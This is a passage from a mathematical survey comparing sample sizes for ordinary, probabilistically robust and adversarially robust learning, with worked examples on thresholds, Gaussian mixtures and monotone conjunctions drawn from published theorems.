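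Imagine K random perturbations of each training example, which only the proof uses. The share of errors among them typically differs from s by at most about 1/(2√K), so with K of order L²/ε² the loss computed from this sample is accurate to within ε on average. As with finite perturbation sets, there are at most (eNK/d)^d patterns of estimated losses. By a standard lemma of Massart, a set of M patterns with values between 0 and 1 has Rademacher complexity at most √(2 ln M / N). Here this is of order √(d ln(NK/d)/N), where L appears only inside the logarithm, through K. The required sample size drops to order

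(d ln(L/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

For min(s/ρ, 1) at ρ = 0.01, L² is 10,000. The second bound has no L² factor, only the logarithm, which is about 7.6 at ε = 0.05.

Learning under these losses can be possible even when d is infinite. Raman and colleagues consider the hypotheses sign(sin(ωx)) for all real ω, a class with infinite VC dimension, and perturbations that multiply x by a number drawn uniformly from [−1, 1]. The points cx and −cx get opposite labels when ω ≠ 0, so every such hypothesis errs on exactly half of the perturbations of every x ≠ 0. The class therefore has only two distinct loss functions, one for ω = 0 and one for all other ω, which a learner can easily compare. Ordinary learning is impossible for this class, but probabilistic robustness has no advantage over adversarial robustness here. The worst-case loss also gives only two loss functions, because every hypothesis with ω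 ≠ 0 errs on some perturbation of every x ≠ 0.

### Competing with a stricter tolerance

A gradual loss can also give a guarantee for the original loss with its jump. Raman and colleagues choose two tolerances ρ* < ρ and define a ramp loss that is 0 up to s = ρ*, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 at s = ρ. For ρ* = 0.05 and ρ = 0.10 the three losses are:

| Share of errors s | Loss at ρ = 0.10 | Ramp loss | Loss at ρ* = 0.05 |
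|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ramp loss is never below the loss at ρ and never above the loss at ρ*. Raman and colleagues call the resulting argument "sandwich uniform convergence", because only the middle loss needs to converge uniformly. The learner never has to compute the ramp loss. It runs PRERM at the stricter tolerance ρ* and outputs ĥ. Let h* be the hypothesis with the lowest true risk at ρ*. Then:

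- R_ρ(ĥ) is at most the true ramp loss of ĥ.
- By uniform convergence, this is at most the training ramp loss of ĥ plus ε/2.
- The training ramp loss of ĥ is at most its training risk at ρ*.
- PRERM minimises the training risk at ρ*, so that of ĥ is at most that of h*.
- The training risk of h* at ρ* is at most its true risk plus ε/2, because h* does not depend on the training data and its observed frequency of failures is close to the true one.

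So R_ρ(ĥ) exceeds the lowest R_ρ* in the class by at most ε. The discontinuous losses need not converge uniformly at either tolerance. Margin theory already used a similar argument to compare a classifier's error rate with the lowest rate at which any hypothesis errs or comes too close to erring.

The ramp has slope 1/(ρ − ρ*), so the first bound for gradual losses gives Theorem 9 of Raman and colleagues, with a sample size of order

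( d/(ρ − ρ*)² · ln(1/((ρ − ρ*)ε)) + ln(1/δ) ) / ε².

For ρ = 0.10 and ρ* = 0.05, the factor 1/(ρ − ρ*)² is 400. Since the ramp loss lies between 0 and 1, the counting bound removes this factor and leaves the logarithm, which is about 6 at ε = 0.05.

The effect of the stricter benchmark depends on the class. In the threshold example, the lowest risk is 0.08 at ρ = 0.10 and 0.09 at ρ* = 0.05, so the learner's target rises by only 0.01. On the hard classes with a shared region of measure 0.10, every hypothesis has a risk of 1 on the centres at ρ* = 0.05, so the guarantee still holds but is vacuous.

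With ρ* = 0.10 and ρ = 0.11, the benchmark on those classes can be 0 and the guarantee is informative. To fail at ρ = 0.11, a hypothesis must have its own region of measure more than 0.01 near a centre. At most 89 separate regions of that size fit beside the shared region, but a group with m = 4 needs 165 regions per centre, and larger groups need many more. Nearly all hypotheses in a large group are therefore within the tolerance at any given centre, and the learner has few failing ones to exclude. At ρ = 0.10, regions of any positive measure cause failure, so the learner may have to exclude arbitrarily many hypotheses.

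### What adversarial training guarantees

RERM can take the place of PRERM in this argument. Set ρ* = 0, so that the ramp rises from s = 0 to s = ρ. The worst-case robust loss is at least as large as this ramp loss, because a hypothesis with s > 0 errs on at least one perturbation. The same steps show that the output of RERM satisfies

R_ρ(ĥ) ≤ (lowest R_rob in the class) + ε.

Theorem 10 of Raman and colleagues gives a sample size of order

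( d/ρ² · ln(1/(ρε)) + ln(1/δ) ) / ε².

The factor 1/ρ² is 10,000 at ρ = 0.01, and the counting bound again leaves only the logarithm.

This result covers every class of finite VC dimension, including those on which no amount of data guarantees that adversarial training (RERM) will produce a classifier that withstands the worst perturbation. Even on those classes, with enough data, RERM produces a classifier that withstands all but a share ρ of each perturbation set.

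RERM does not need to know μ. The guarantee applies to any measure fixed before training, such as the uniform measure or a model of sensor noise. It does not cover a measure chosen after inspecting the trained classifier, because that measure could concentrate on the classifier's errors. Montasser's proof for votes relies on the same distinction. In the realizable case, RERM has an expected error of order d/N, up to a logarithm, on perturbations fixed in advance. Averaging over μ and applying Markov's inequality then gives an expected R_ρ of order d/(ρN), again up to a logarithm.

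The argument with K random copies improves this further. When some hypothesis has zero robust risk, RERM makes no errors on any perturbation of its training examples, so it also fits the random copies, which are used only in the proof and never drawn. It therefore has the same guarantee as ERM with 1/ρ copies per example, and needs order (d log(1/ρ) log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

Raman and colleagues point out that one can also fix the number of examples, N, and solve for ρ. In their bound, ρ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as much data. In the counting bound, 1/ρ appears only inside a logarithm, so each additional batch of order d/ε² examples divides the guaranteed ρ by a constant factor.

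Practical adversarial training finds only some of the damaging perturbations, but this affects the sandwich argument less than it affects the proofs for votes. The sandwich argument requires a low ramp loss on the training data, which can be estimated by testing random perturbations of the training inputs. If the estimate is low, the bound on R_ρ holds for any hypothesis in the class, however it was trained. However, large neural networks usually have a VC dimension well above their number of training examples, which makes all of these bounds uninformative.

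### How closely the bounds match ERM

The table compares sample sizes, omitting terms in log(1/δ) and logarithms of 1/ε. The direct bounds, except those for ordinary ERM and the vote, come from Markov's inequality or contraction. The counting bounds come from counting labellings of randomly perturbed copies.

| Learner | Benchmark | Assumption | Direct bound | Counting bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
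| ERM, ordinary goal | lowest R | none | d/ε² | – |
| ERM on random perturbations | zero errors | some h has A(h) = 0 | d/(ρε), one copy each | d log(1/ρ)/ε, 1/ρ copies each |
| ERM on a gradual loss (Raman and colleagues) | lowest value of that loss | Lipschitz constant L | L²d/ε² | d log L/ε², for losses in [0, 1] |
| PRERM at ρ* (Raman and colleagues) | lowest R_ρ* | ρ* < ρ | d/((ρ − ρ*)²ε²) | d log(1/(ρ − ρ*))/ε² |
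| RERM (Raman and colleagues) | lowest R_rob | ρ > 0 | d/(ρ²ε²) | d log(1/ρ)/ε² |
| Vote over RERM (Hanneke and Shaeiri) | lowest R_rob | none | d/ε² | – |

The second row assumes a realizable problem, so it should be compared with ERM's realizable rate of d/ε. The other rows are agnostic.

Raman and colleagues describe the sample sizes for gradual losses as "close to what one would require in the standard PAC learning setup". That description is accurate for the dependence on d and ε. The direct bounds for PRERM and RERM match ERM in the same limited sense, since they are linear in d but contain factors such as 400 or 10,000.

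All the robust entries in the table are upper bounds, so a large factor does not mean that a learner needs that much data. Raman and colleagues prove no lower bound that grows with 1/ρ, and the counting argument shows that the factors 1/ρ² and 1/(ρ − ρ*)² are not necessary. The lower bounds for ordinary learning still apply in the worst case over μ.

The remaining logarithm is sometimes necessary for proper learners. If there are k equally likely perturbations and the tolerance is just below 1/k, one wrong perturbation exceeds the tolerance, so R_ρ equals R_rob. By the argument with 3m points, a proper learner may then need order log k examples, which is order log(1/ρ), even when d = 1. The counting bound for RERM has the same order when d = 1 and ε and δ are fixed.

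The hard classes with shared regions give a similar result for PRERM. If the shared region has measure ρ* and each small region has measure just above ρ − ρ*, about 1/(ρ − ρ*) small regions fit around a centre when ρ* is small. That is enough to make proper learners fail when they have up to order log(1/(ρ − ρ*)) examples.

An improper learner can avoid the logarithm when the benchmark is the lowest robust risk. Hanneke and Shaeiri's vote reaches this benchmark at the ordinary agnostic rate. Because R_ρ never exceeds R_rob, the vote also meets the probabilistic guarantee at every ρ. Against this benchmark, tolerating some errors therefore does not reduce the order of the number of examples a vote needs in the worst case, but it makes learning possible for a single model. When the benchmark is R_ρ* with ρ* > 0, the vote has no such guarantee, and PRERM's bound seems to be the best available.

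## Gaussian data: one example against many

On the hardest data distribution for each goal, a learner that predicts by vote needs no more examples for adversarial robustness than for ordinary learning. On a particular distribution, robustness can still require more. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a mixture of two Gaussians in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. One example is enough for ordinary classification in this model, while adversarial robustness needs a number that grows roughly as √p, where p is the data dimension. Their lower bound applies to every learner, including those that vote. In the same model, a classifier built from one example is already probabilistically robust at extremely small tolerances.

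### The model and its sample sizes

An input x is a list of p numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs labelled +1 have mean vector θ and those labelled −1 have mean −θ, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The learner does not know θ, which has Euclidean length √p (for example, every entry could be +1 or −1). The adversary may change each coordinate by at most γ.

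A linear classifier has a weight vector w and predicts the sign of the score ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_p x_p. Multiplying a training input by its label gives a noisy copy of θ, so a simple learner averages these products over its N examples and uses the average as w. Schmidt and colleagues prove three bounds, the first two of which hold with high probability over the training data:

- With N = 1, the averaging classifier has ordinary risk at most β if σ ≤ p^(1/4) / (5√(ln(1/β))).
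- The averaging classifier has robust risk at most 1% if σ ≤ p^(1/4)/32 and N ≥ 64γ²√p, for γ between p^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For smaller γ, one example is enough.
- Every learner has an expected robust risk of at least ½(1 − 1/p) if N ≤ γ²σ²/(8 ln p). This bound averages over mean vectors θ with independent standard normal entries, whose length is close to √p.

If σ is a constant times p^(1/4) and γ is fixed, the number of examples needed for robustness is therefore between order √p/log p and order √p. A robust risk of 1/2 is no better than that of a classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1.

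The theorems describe how sample sizes grow, but their constants are far from practical. For example, with γ = 1/4 and the largest σ that the one-example guarantee allows at β = 0.01, the lower bound rules out learning from a single example only when p exceeds about 10^11.

### A calculation in 10,000 dimensions

The effect appears in much smaller dimensions, for example when p = 10,000, the mean vector has entries ±1, σ = 5 and γ = 0.25. This noise level is above what the theorems allow, so the effect is calculated directly. The learner sees one example and uses w = yx.

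On a fresh example, the score multiplied by the label is positive exactly when the classifier is right. Four quantities determine how often that happens:

- **Signal.** The average of this product is ⟨w, θ⟩, which is about 10,000.
- **Test noise.** The product varies with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. Here ‖w‖₂ is about 510, so the noise is about 2,550.
- **Worst perturbation.** The adversary moves every coordinate by γ in whichever direction hurts. This lowers the product by γ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. That sum is about 40,700, so the shift is about 10,200.
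- **Random perturbation.** If each coordinate moves by a uniform random amount between −γ and γ, most of the effects cancel. The total shift has standard deviation γ‖w‖₂/√3, or about 74, and only 1% of random perturbations lower the product by more than about 170.

| Goal | Shift the classifier must withstand | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.004% |
| Probabilistically robust, ρ = 0.01 | 170 | 0.006% |
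| Adversarially robust | 10,200 | 53% |

The adversarial figure is typically between 45% and 60%. It depends on the training example, because the signal varies by about 500 from one example to another.

The worst perturbation has a Euclidean length of 25, compared with about 500 for the noise already in each input. It still does damage because every coordinate pushes the score in the same direction, which produces a shift 138 times the standard deviation of the shift from a random perturbation.

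At this size, averaging three examples is enough to reduce the robust risk to about 0.5%. The gap becomes large only as p grows. With p = 10^8 and σ = 50, one example still gives an ordinary risk of about 0.003%, but the worst shift is ten times the signal. The averaging classifier needs about 104 examples to bring its robust risk below 50%, and about 120 to bring it below 1%.

### How small the tolerance can be

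Schmidt and colleagues left open how much easier robustness becomes without an adversary. For random perturbations in this model, one example is enough even when ρ shrinks very quickly with p.

The shift from a random perturbation is a sum of p independent terms with mean zero, and the i-th term is at most γ|w_i| in size. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it lowers the score by more than t is at most

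exp( −t² / (2γ²‖w‖₂²) ).

Let σ = c₁p^(1/4) for a small constant c₁. The noise in the single training example dominates w, so ‖w‖₂ is about σ√p = c₁p^(3/4). The signal is about p and the test noise σ‖w‖₂ is about c₁²p, which is small compared with the signal. Now choose t = p/10. The probability above becomes at most

exp( −√p / (200γ²c₁²) ).

This value has the form exp(−c√p). For any tolerance ρ at or above it, the classifier fails at an input only if the input's unperturbed score is below a tenth of the signal, which is almost as rare as an ordinary error. In the example with p = 10,000, by the same inequality, the probabilistically robust risk is below 1% even at ρ = 10^(−200).

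The worst-case shift scales with ‖w‖₁ rather than ‖w‖₂, and ‖w‖₁ can be up to √p times as large. In the example it is 80 times as large. With one example, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8σp, so the worst-case shift is about 0.8γσp. This is of order p^(5/4), so it exceeds the signal p once p is large enough. Averaging N examples divides the noise in w by √N, and the worst-case shift falls below the signal once N is of order γ²σ², or equivalently γ²√p.

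This gap is similar in size to the one in the 2022 theorem. At ρ = exp(−c√p), √p is proportional to ln(1/ρ), so the extra data that the tolerance saves is again at most logarithmic in 1/ρ. However, the Gaussian gap concerns actual learning, and improper learners cannot avoid it. In the example, the classifier with w = θ has a signal of 10,000, test noise of 500 and a worst shift of 2,500, so even its worst-case score is 15 standard deviations above zero. The benchmark risk is therefore practically zero for all three goals, so different benchmarks do not explain the gap either.

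### Why no learner avoids the cost

The proof of the lower bound uses the distribution of θ given the training data. When the entries of θ are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, this distribution is Gaussian. Its mean θ̂ is the average that the simple learner uses, multiplied by N/(σ² + N).

Given the training data, a fresh input with label +1 follows a Gaussian distribution centred at θ̂, and one with label −1 follows a Gaussian with the same spread centred at −θ̂. If every entry of θ̂ is at most γ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract θ̂ from inputs labelled +1 and add it to inputs labelled −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

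The adversary can do this as long as no entry of θ̂ exceeds γ in absolute value. Each entry has standard deviation √(N/(σ² + N)), and the largest of the p entries is typically about √(2 ln p) times that. This stays below γ until N reaches order γ²σ²/log p, which gives the bound. With p = 10^8, σ = 50 and γ = 0.25, directly calculating the probability that every entry stays within γ shows that every learner with four examples or fewer has an expected robust risk of at least 48%. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, generalised the problem and proved that a particular learning rule is optimal for random means, which determines the sample size more precisely.

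A learner that knows something about θ in advance can do better than the bound, because the bound averages over mean vectors pointing in all directions. Schmidt and colleagues suggest building such knowledge into a model as one way to reduce the data needed for robustness.

The attack applies the same shift to every input in a class, and this shift depends on the training data but not on the classifier. The lower bound therefore also applies without an attacker if the class means in deployment differ from those in training by up to γ per coordinate in an unfavourable direction. Probabilistic robustness does not protect against such a change. Perturbations aligned this closely with θ̂ are rare enough under the uniform measure to fall within the tolerance, but a change in the class means shifts every input this way.

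### Data on which a non-linear classifier closes the gap

The number of extra samples robust learning needs depends on the data distribution as well as on the adversary. Schmidt and colleagues show this with a second model, in which every coordinate of an input is +1 or −1. Each coordinate agrees with yθ_i with probability 1/2 + τ, where θ is an unknown vector of ±1 entries. If τ is at least a constant times p^(−1/4), one example again gives a linear classifier with ordinary risk of at most 1%.

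When p = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, the classifier w = yx from one example has a signal of about 400 and test noise of about 100. With γ = 0.1, the worst perturbation shifts the score by 1,000, so the classifier fails on almost every input. A random perturbation shifts the score by more than about 13 only 1% of the time. Schmidt and colleagues prove that any learner restricted to linear classifiers needs on the order of √p/log p examples for adversarial robustness when γ and τ are both of order p^(−1/4).

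A small change to the classifier removes this requirement. Before computing the score, the classifier rounds each coordinate to +1 if it is at least 0 and to −1 otherwise. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change the sign of a coordinate that was +1 or −1, so rounding recovers the original input exactly. One example is then enough for a robust risk of at most 1% at any γ < 1. On these data, tolerating a share ρ of errors reduces the number of examples needed for linear classifiers, but not for a learner that can add the rounding step. Rounding does not help in the Gaussian model, where the lower bound also covers non-linear classifiers.

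### The best achievable accuracy

Robey and colleagues also studied two Gaussians, but asked how well a classifier can do when θ is known. Their Proposition 4.1 therefore concerns the best achievable accuracy and does not give a sample size. They draw perturbations uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius γ, whereas Schmidt and colleagues let every coordinate change by up to γ, so a perturbation can have Euclidean length γ√p.

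Set σ = 1 and suppose γ < ‖θ‖₂. For a linear classifier, the perturbations that cause an error at a given input form a cap, the part of the radius-γ ball beyond a flat cut. Let v_ρ be the distance from the centre of the ball to a cap that contains a share ρ of the ball. The classifier fails at an input exactly when the input is on the wrong side of the boundary or within v_ρ of it. So a linear classifier is probabilistically robust at radius γ exactly where it is adversarially robust at the smaller radius v_ρ.

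At ρ = 0 the radius v_ρ is γ, and at ρ = 1/2 it is 0. For fixed ρ between these values and large p, Robey and colleagues show that

v_ρ ≈ γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√p,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Here Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With equally common classes, the lowest risk of a linear classifier is Φ(−(‖θ‖₂ − v_ρ)), compared with Φ(−‖θ‖₂) for the ordinary goal. The difference is of order 1/√p for any fixed ρ above 0, but it stays constant as p grows when ρ = 0.

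For ‖θ‖₂ = 2 and γ = 1, the lowest ordinary risk is 2.3% and the lowest robust risk is 15.9%, whatever p is. At ρ = 0.01, the lowest probabilistically robust risk is about 3.8% for p = 100 and 2.4% for p = 10,000.

Robey and colleagues describe the change at ρ = 0 as a phase transition, but it is a jump only in the limit of large p. In any given dimension, v_ρ rises continuously to γ as ρ falls to 0. When the classes are equally common, the same classifier, w = θ, is optimal for all three goals, and only its risk differs between them. The result therefore does not show that adversarial training sacrifices ordinary accuracy on balanced data of this kind. When the classes are not equally common, the best cut-off depends on the goal.

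The radius v_ρ also has consequences for sample size. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, studied how fast a learner's robust risk approaches the lowest possible value. Their analysis covers unknown covariances and drops the restriction to low noise. The excess risk is roughly of order

e^(−r²/8) · p/N,

where r measures the separation of the classes after the adversary has moved them as close together as it can. For Euclidean perturbations and σ = 1, r is 2(‖θ‖₂ − γ), compared with 2‖θ‖₂ for ordinary learning. To reach the same excess risk, the robust learner therefore needs about exp(γ‖θ‖₂ − γ²/2) times as many examples. This factor is constant if γ is of order 1/‖θ‖₂, and it can be polynomial or even exponential in p for larger perturbations and separations. In the exponential case, however, the lowest ordinary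 risk is already exponentially small, so the comparison involves differences far below any practical ε.

For linear classifiers, replacing γ with v_ρ gives the corresponding factor for probabilistic robustness. With ‖θ‖₂ = 5, γ = 1, p = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, adversarial robustness multiplies the number of examples needed by about 90, and probabilistic robustness by about 1.12. These factors ignore lower-order terms in the rates.

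### One distribution and the hardest distribution

The optimal rates of Hanneke and Shaeiri are compatible with the Gaussian gap because they concern the hardest distribution for each goal, where even ordinary learning of linear classifiers needs many examples. Linear classifiers of the kind above have VC dimension p. Suppose the inputs are p vectors, each with a single non-zero coordinate in a different position, all equally likely and with arbitrary labels. A linear classifier can fit any labelling, so the problem is realizable, but knowing the label of one vector doesn't help predict the others. A learner is wrong on about half of the vectors it has not seen. For an expected risk of 1%, it must see all but 2% of them, which takes about p·ln 50 examples, or 39,000 for p = 10,000. If the non-zero coordinates are large enough, perturbations of size γ make no difference, and the robust goals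 need just as many examples.

Order p examples are also enough for all three goals at a fixed ε and δ, and linear classifiers do not need a vote. A linear classifier incurs a robust loss exactly when ⟨w, yx⟩ is at most γ‖w‖₁. For the probabilistic loss, the threshold is different but depends only on w and ρ, because the effect of a random shift on the score does not depend on x. In either case, the examples with loss 1 are those for which yx lies on one side of a hyperplane. Both loss classes therefore have VC dimension at most p + 1, so RERM and PRERM succeed with order p examples. Schmidt and colleagues asked in 2018 whether order p examples still suffice for half-spaces against an adversary at test time, and this result shows that they do.

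The table gives the order of the number of examples needed to reach a fixed small risk. The Gaussian row is for σ of order p^(1/4) and a fixed γ, and the two binary rows are for τ and γ of order p^(−1/4).

| Data and learner | Ordinary | Probabilistically robust, ρ ≥ exp(−c√p) | Adversarially robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians, any learner | 1 | 1 | between √p/log p and √p |
| Binary coordinates, linear classifiers only | 1 | 1 | at least √p/log p |
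| Binary coordinates, any learner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hardest distribution, linear benchmark | p | p | p |

On the two Gaussians, every coordinate carries information about the same label, so a single example is enough to estimate θ accurately enough for ordinary classification. Adversarial robustness requires a more accurate estimate, but still fewer examples than the hardest distribution would require. A guarantee of order p for both goals therefore doesn't show the difference between needing 1 example and needing order √p. That difference can arise only on data where ordinary learning needs far fewer examples than in its worst case.

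## An exponential gap when perturbations can change the true label

So far, a perturbed input g(x) has kept the label y of the original input x, so a classifier errs at g(x) if its answer differs from y. This is reasonable when perturbations are too small to change the correct answer. If they can change it, one can instead compare the classifier's answer with the true label of g(x). Under that definition, adversarial robustness can need exponentially more examples than ordinary learning, even for learners that predict by voting. For some kinds of random noise, probabilistic robustness avoids this increase.

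### Two definitions of an error

The second definition requires a true rule c that labels every possible input, including inputs that never occur in the data. The two robust risks of a hypothesis h are

original label: Pr[ h(g(x)) ≠ c(x) for at least one g in G ]

true label: Pr[ h(g(x)) ≠ c(g(x)) for at least one g in G ]

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the first "constant in the ball" and the second "exact in the ball". The ball is the set of perturbed versions of x.

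A conjunction is a rule that labels an input 1 when certain bits all have required values, and it is monotone if every required value is 1. Suppose inputs are three-bit strings, all eight equally likely. The true rule c labels only 111 as 1, and the adversary may flip one bit.

| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Robust risk, original label | Robust risk, true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| c itself | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
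| Always 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

With original labels, c fails at 111, because one flip changes its output to 0, and at 110, 101 and 011, because one flip changes its output to 1. The constant classifier fails only at 111, so it does better than c, even though c is the true rule. With true labels, c cannot fail, but the constant classifier fails at all four inputs, because each is at most one flip from 111, where the correct output is 1.

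Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) point out in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* that the two definitions usually agree for images and speech, because small perturbations rarely change how a person would label the input. But Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, contrasts CIFAR-10, where classes such as boats and dogs are far apart, with handwritten digits, where a small change can turn a 3 into an 8. The definition based on true labels is more natural when much of the data lies close to the boundary between classes.

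With true labels, c has zero risk for all three learning goals. If c belongs to the hypothesis class, all three benchmarks are therefore zero, so differences in sample size cannot come from the benchmarks. But a training example gives only the label of x, so a learner cannot compute the robust loss even on its own training data, and therefore cannot run RERM without further information.

### Errors too rare for a sample to reveal

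Thresholds on a line show the difficulty. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], let the true threshold be 0, and let shifts have length at most 0.1. A learner that outputs a slightly larger threshold t is wrong only between 0 and t. However short this interval is, an adversary can move every input within 0.1 of it into the interval, so the robust risk is about 0.1. Having several classifiers vote does not help, because if the vote is wrong at even one point near 0, it fails on all inputs within 0.1 of that point. No finite sample identifies the threshold exactly, so no sample size brings the robust risk below 0.1.

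Random shifts rarely land in such a short interval. If all shifts are equally likely, at most a fraction t/0.2 of them land in it, so when ρ = 0.05, the classifier passes at every input if t is at most 0.01. About 740 examples are enough to make t this small with probability 95%.

Diochnos and colleagues note that half-spaces with real-valued coefficients are impossible to learn for the same reason, but they consider this setting unrealistic because computers store numbers with finite precision. With bit strings, a large enough sample determines the true rule, so the question is how large the sample must be.

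Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, prove a lower bound for robustly learning monotone conjunctions of p bits under the uniform distribution. Suppose the adversary may flip b bits, where b grows with p but is at most p/4. Then for every constant κ < 2 and all large enough p, any robust learner needs at least 2^(κb) examples. Ordinary learning needs on the order of p examples.

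The proof applies directly to p = 100 and b = 25.

1. Take two monotone conjunctions, c₁ and c₂, that each require 50 bits to be 1 and have no bits in common. A random input satisfies either one with probability 2^(−50). With up to 3.9 × 10^14 examples, the chance is at least 1/2 that every example has the label 0 under both rules, which leaves the learner unable to tell them apart.
2. At least half of all inputs have 25 or more ones among the 50 bits of c₂. The adversary flips the remaining zeros, of which there are at most 25. The correct answer is now 1 under c₂ but, except in a negligible share of cases, still 0 under c₁.
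3. Whatever h answers at this perturbed input, it disagrees with one of the two rules. The robust risks of h against c₁ and c₂ therefore add up to at least about 1/2.

If a coin flip decides which rule is true, the expected robust risk is at least about 1/4 when the sample is uninformative, and at least about 1/8 overall. A learner that met the target for ε = δ = 0.05 would have an expected robust risk below 0.1, so no learner can meet it with 3.9 × 10^14 examples. An uninformative sample doesn't prevent ordinary learning, because the classifier that always answers 0 has an ordinary risk of 2^(−50).

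When the budget b is only of order log p, a number of examples polynomial in p can be enough. Gourdeau and colleagues proved this in 2019 for monotone conjunctions, under any distribution that gives neighbouring strings similar probabilities. In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues extended the result to decision lists, which are chains of if–then rules, provided each condition involves a bounded number of bits. Their learner runs an ordinary algorithm with a target error so small that log p flips cannot enlarge the region of errors beyond probability ε. The required error shrinks only polynomially, although the polynomial has a very high degree.

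### Lower bounds from concentration of measure

Diochnos and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound for a wider range of problems, under two conditions. First, the input distribution must let small perturbations reach almost every input from any region that is not too small, as with uniform bit strings or standard Gaussian vectors. Second, the class of rules must contain pairs that disagree on regions of any chosen probability, down to exponentially small ones, as conjunctions and half-spaces do.

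If distances are scaled so that a typical input has length about p and the budget b is a vanishing fraction of p, every learner needs at least 2^(Ω(b²/p)) examples, where Ω hides a constant factor. This holds even for the very weak target of ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.49. A learner that must withstand every budget that grows more slowly than p needs 2^(Ω(p)) examples.

The proof chooses two rules that disagree on a region of probability about 1/(100N). With probability 99%, none of the N training examples falls in this region, so for at least one of the rules the learner often has an ordinary risk of order 1/N. This small risk becomes a large robust risk because the input distribution is concentrated. For example, if inputs are 10,000 uniform bits, McDiarmid's inequality implies that 99% of them are within 415 flips of any given region of probability one in a million. In general, for inputs of p bits,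 a region of probability 1/N is within order √(p log N) flips of nearly every input. A learner can keep its errors out of the adversary's reach only if this distance exceeds the adversary's budget of b flips, which requires log N to be at least of order b²/p.

This bound covers half-spaces, where it applies to at least half of all possible true rules, so hard cases are common. For bit strings, however, it is informative only when b is larger than about √p, whereas the bound for monotone conjunctions grows exponentially from the first few flips.

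### Random flips and ordinary ERM

The region of probability one in a million is hard to hit by chance. If the inputs are uniform bit strings, a random pattern of flips lands in it once in a million times on average, no matter how many bits it flips. This leads to a bound for probabilistic robustness, using the risk

Pr[ μ{ g : h(g(x)) ≠ c(g(x)) } > ρ ].

The bound follows from standard facts, and there seems to be no published version of it. Let x be a uniformly random string of p bits, and let the perturbation flip a random set of those bits, drawn from any distribution μ that does not depend on x.

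1. A fixed pattern of flips maps the set of strings one-to-one onto itself, so g(x) is again uniform. The probability that h errs at g(x) is therefore its ordinary risk R(h).
2. This holds for every pattern, so the average share of perturbations on which h errs is also R(h).
3. By Markov's inequality, as in the earlier argument for one random perturbation per example, the probabilistically robust risk is at most R(h)/ρ.
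4. Ordinary ERM with risk at most ρε therefore has a probabilistically robust risk of at most ε.

The learner trains on unperturbed examples only and does not need to know μ or the flip budget.

For a finite class H that contains the true rule, ERM reaches risk ε with (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. This follows from summing the earlier single-hypothesis bound, (1 − ε)^N, over the class. There are 2^100 monotone conjunctions of 100 bits, so with ε = δ = 0.05, ordinary learning needs at most about 1,450 examples. Replacing ε with ρε multiplies this bound by 100 when ρ = 0.01.

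| Goal, for 100 bits and ε = δ = 0.05 | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | at most 1,450 |
| Probabilistically robust, ρ = 0.01, any number of random flips | at most 145,000 |
| Adversarially robust, 10 flips | more than 363,000 |
| Adversarially robust, 25 flips | more than 3.9 × 10^14 |

If b grows in proportion to p, the adversarial sample requirement grows exponentially in p, while the probabilistic one grows linearly for fixed ρ and ε. This gap is exponential in the usual sense, unlike the gap in the 2022 theorem restated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, where the two sample sizes differ by a factor of log(1/ρ₀).

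The smaller sample requirement again comes with a weaker guarantee. Suppose the true label is 1 exactly when 50 particular bits are all 1. The classifier that always predicts 0 is then probabilistically robust at ρ = 0.01 on nearly every input, but an adversary that can flip up to 25 bits can make it wrong on 56% of inputs.

### Where the derivation stops working

The first step works only if the noise preserves the input distribution. Random rotations also preserve it when the inputs are uniform on a sphere, so the argument extends to half-spaces on the sphere, with the VC bound for ERM replacing the finite-class bound. Most combinations of data and noise lack this property.

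Gourdeau and colleagues (2019) used an example with two possible rules, one that copies the first bit of the input and one that copies the second. The two bits always agree in the data, so both rules fit any sample perfectly, but an adversary who flips either bit makes the rules disagree. Any learner therefore has an expected robust risk of at least 1/2 for at least one choice of the true rule, however many examples it sees. Gourdeau and colleagues proved more generally that, if the distribution can be arbitrary, only trivial classes, with at most two rules that differ everywhere, are robustly learnable from polynomially many examples against even one flip.

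Random noise causes the same failure. If each bit flips independently with probability 0.1, the first two bits differ in 18% of the perturbed copies of every input, which never happens in the training data. Any classifier is wrong on at least 9% of the copies under one of the two rules, so probabilistic robustness at ρ = 0.05 is also impossible.

In less extreme cases the derivation still works but gives a weaker bound. If the noise makes no input more than M times as likely as before, the average share of errors is at most M·R(h), and the bound on the number of examples grows by a factor of M. Suppose each of 100 independent bits is 1 with probability 0.6, and the noise flips each with probability 0.1. The probability of a 0 rises from 0.40 to 0.42, so the string of all zeros becomes 1.05^100, or about 130, times as likely. M can therefore grow exponentially with p even for mild noise.

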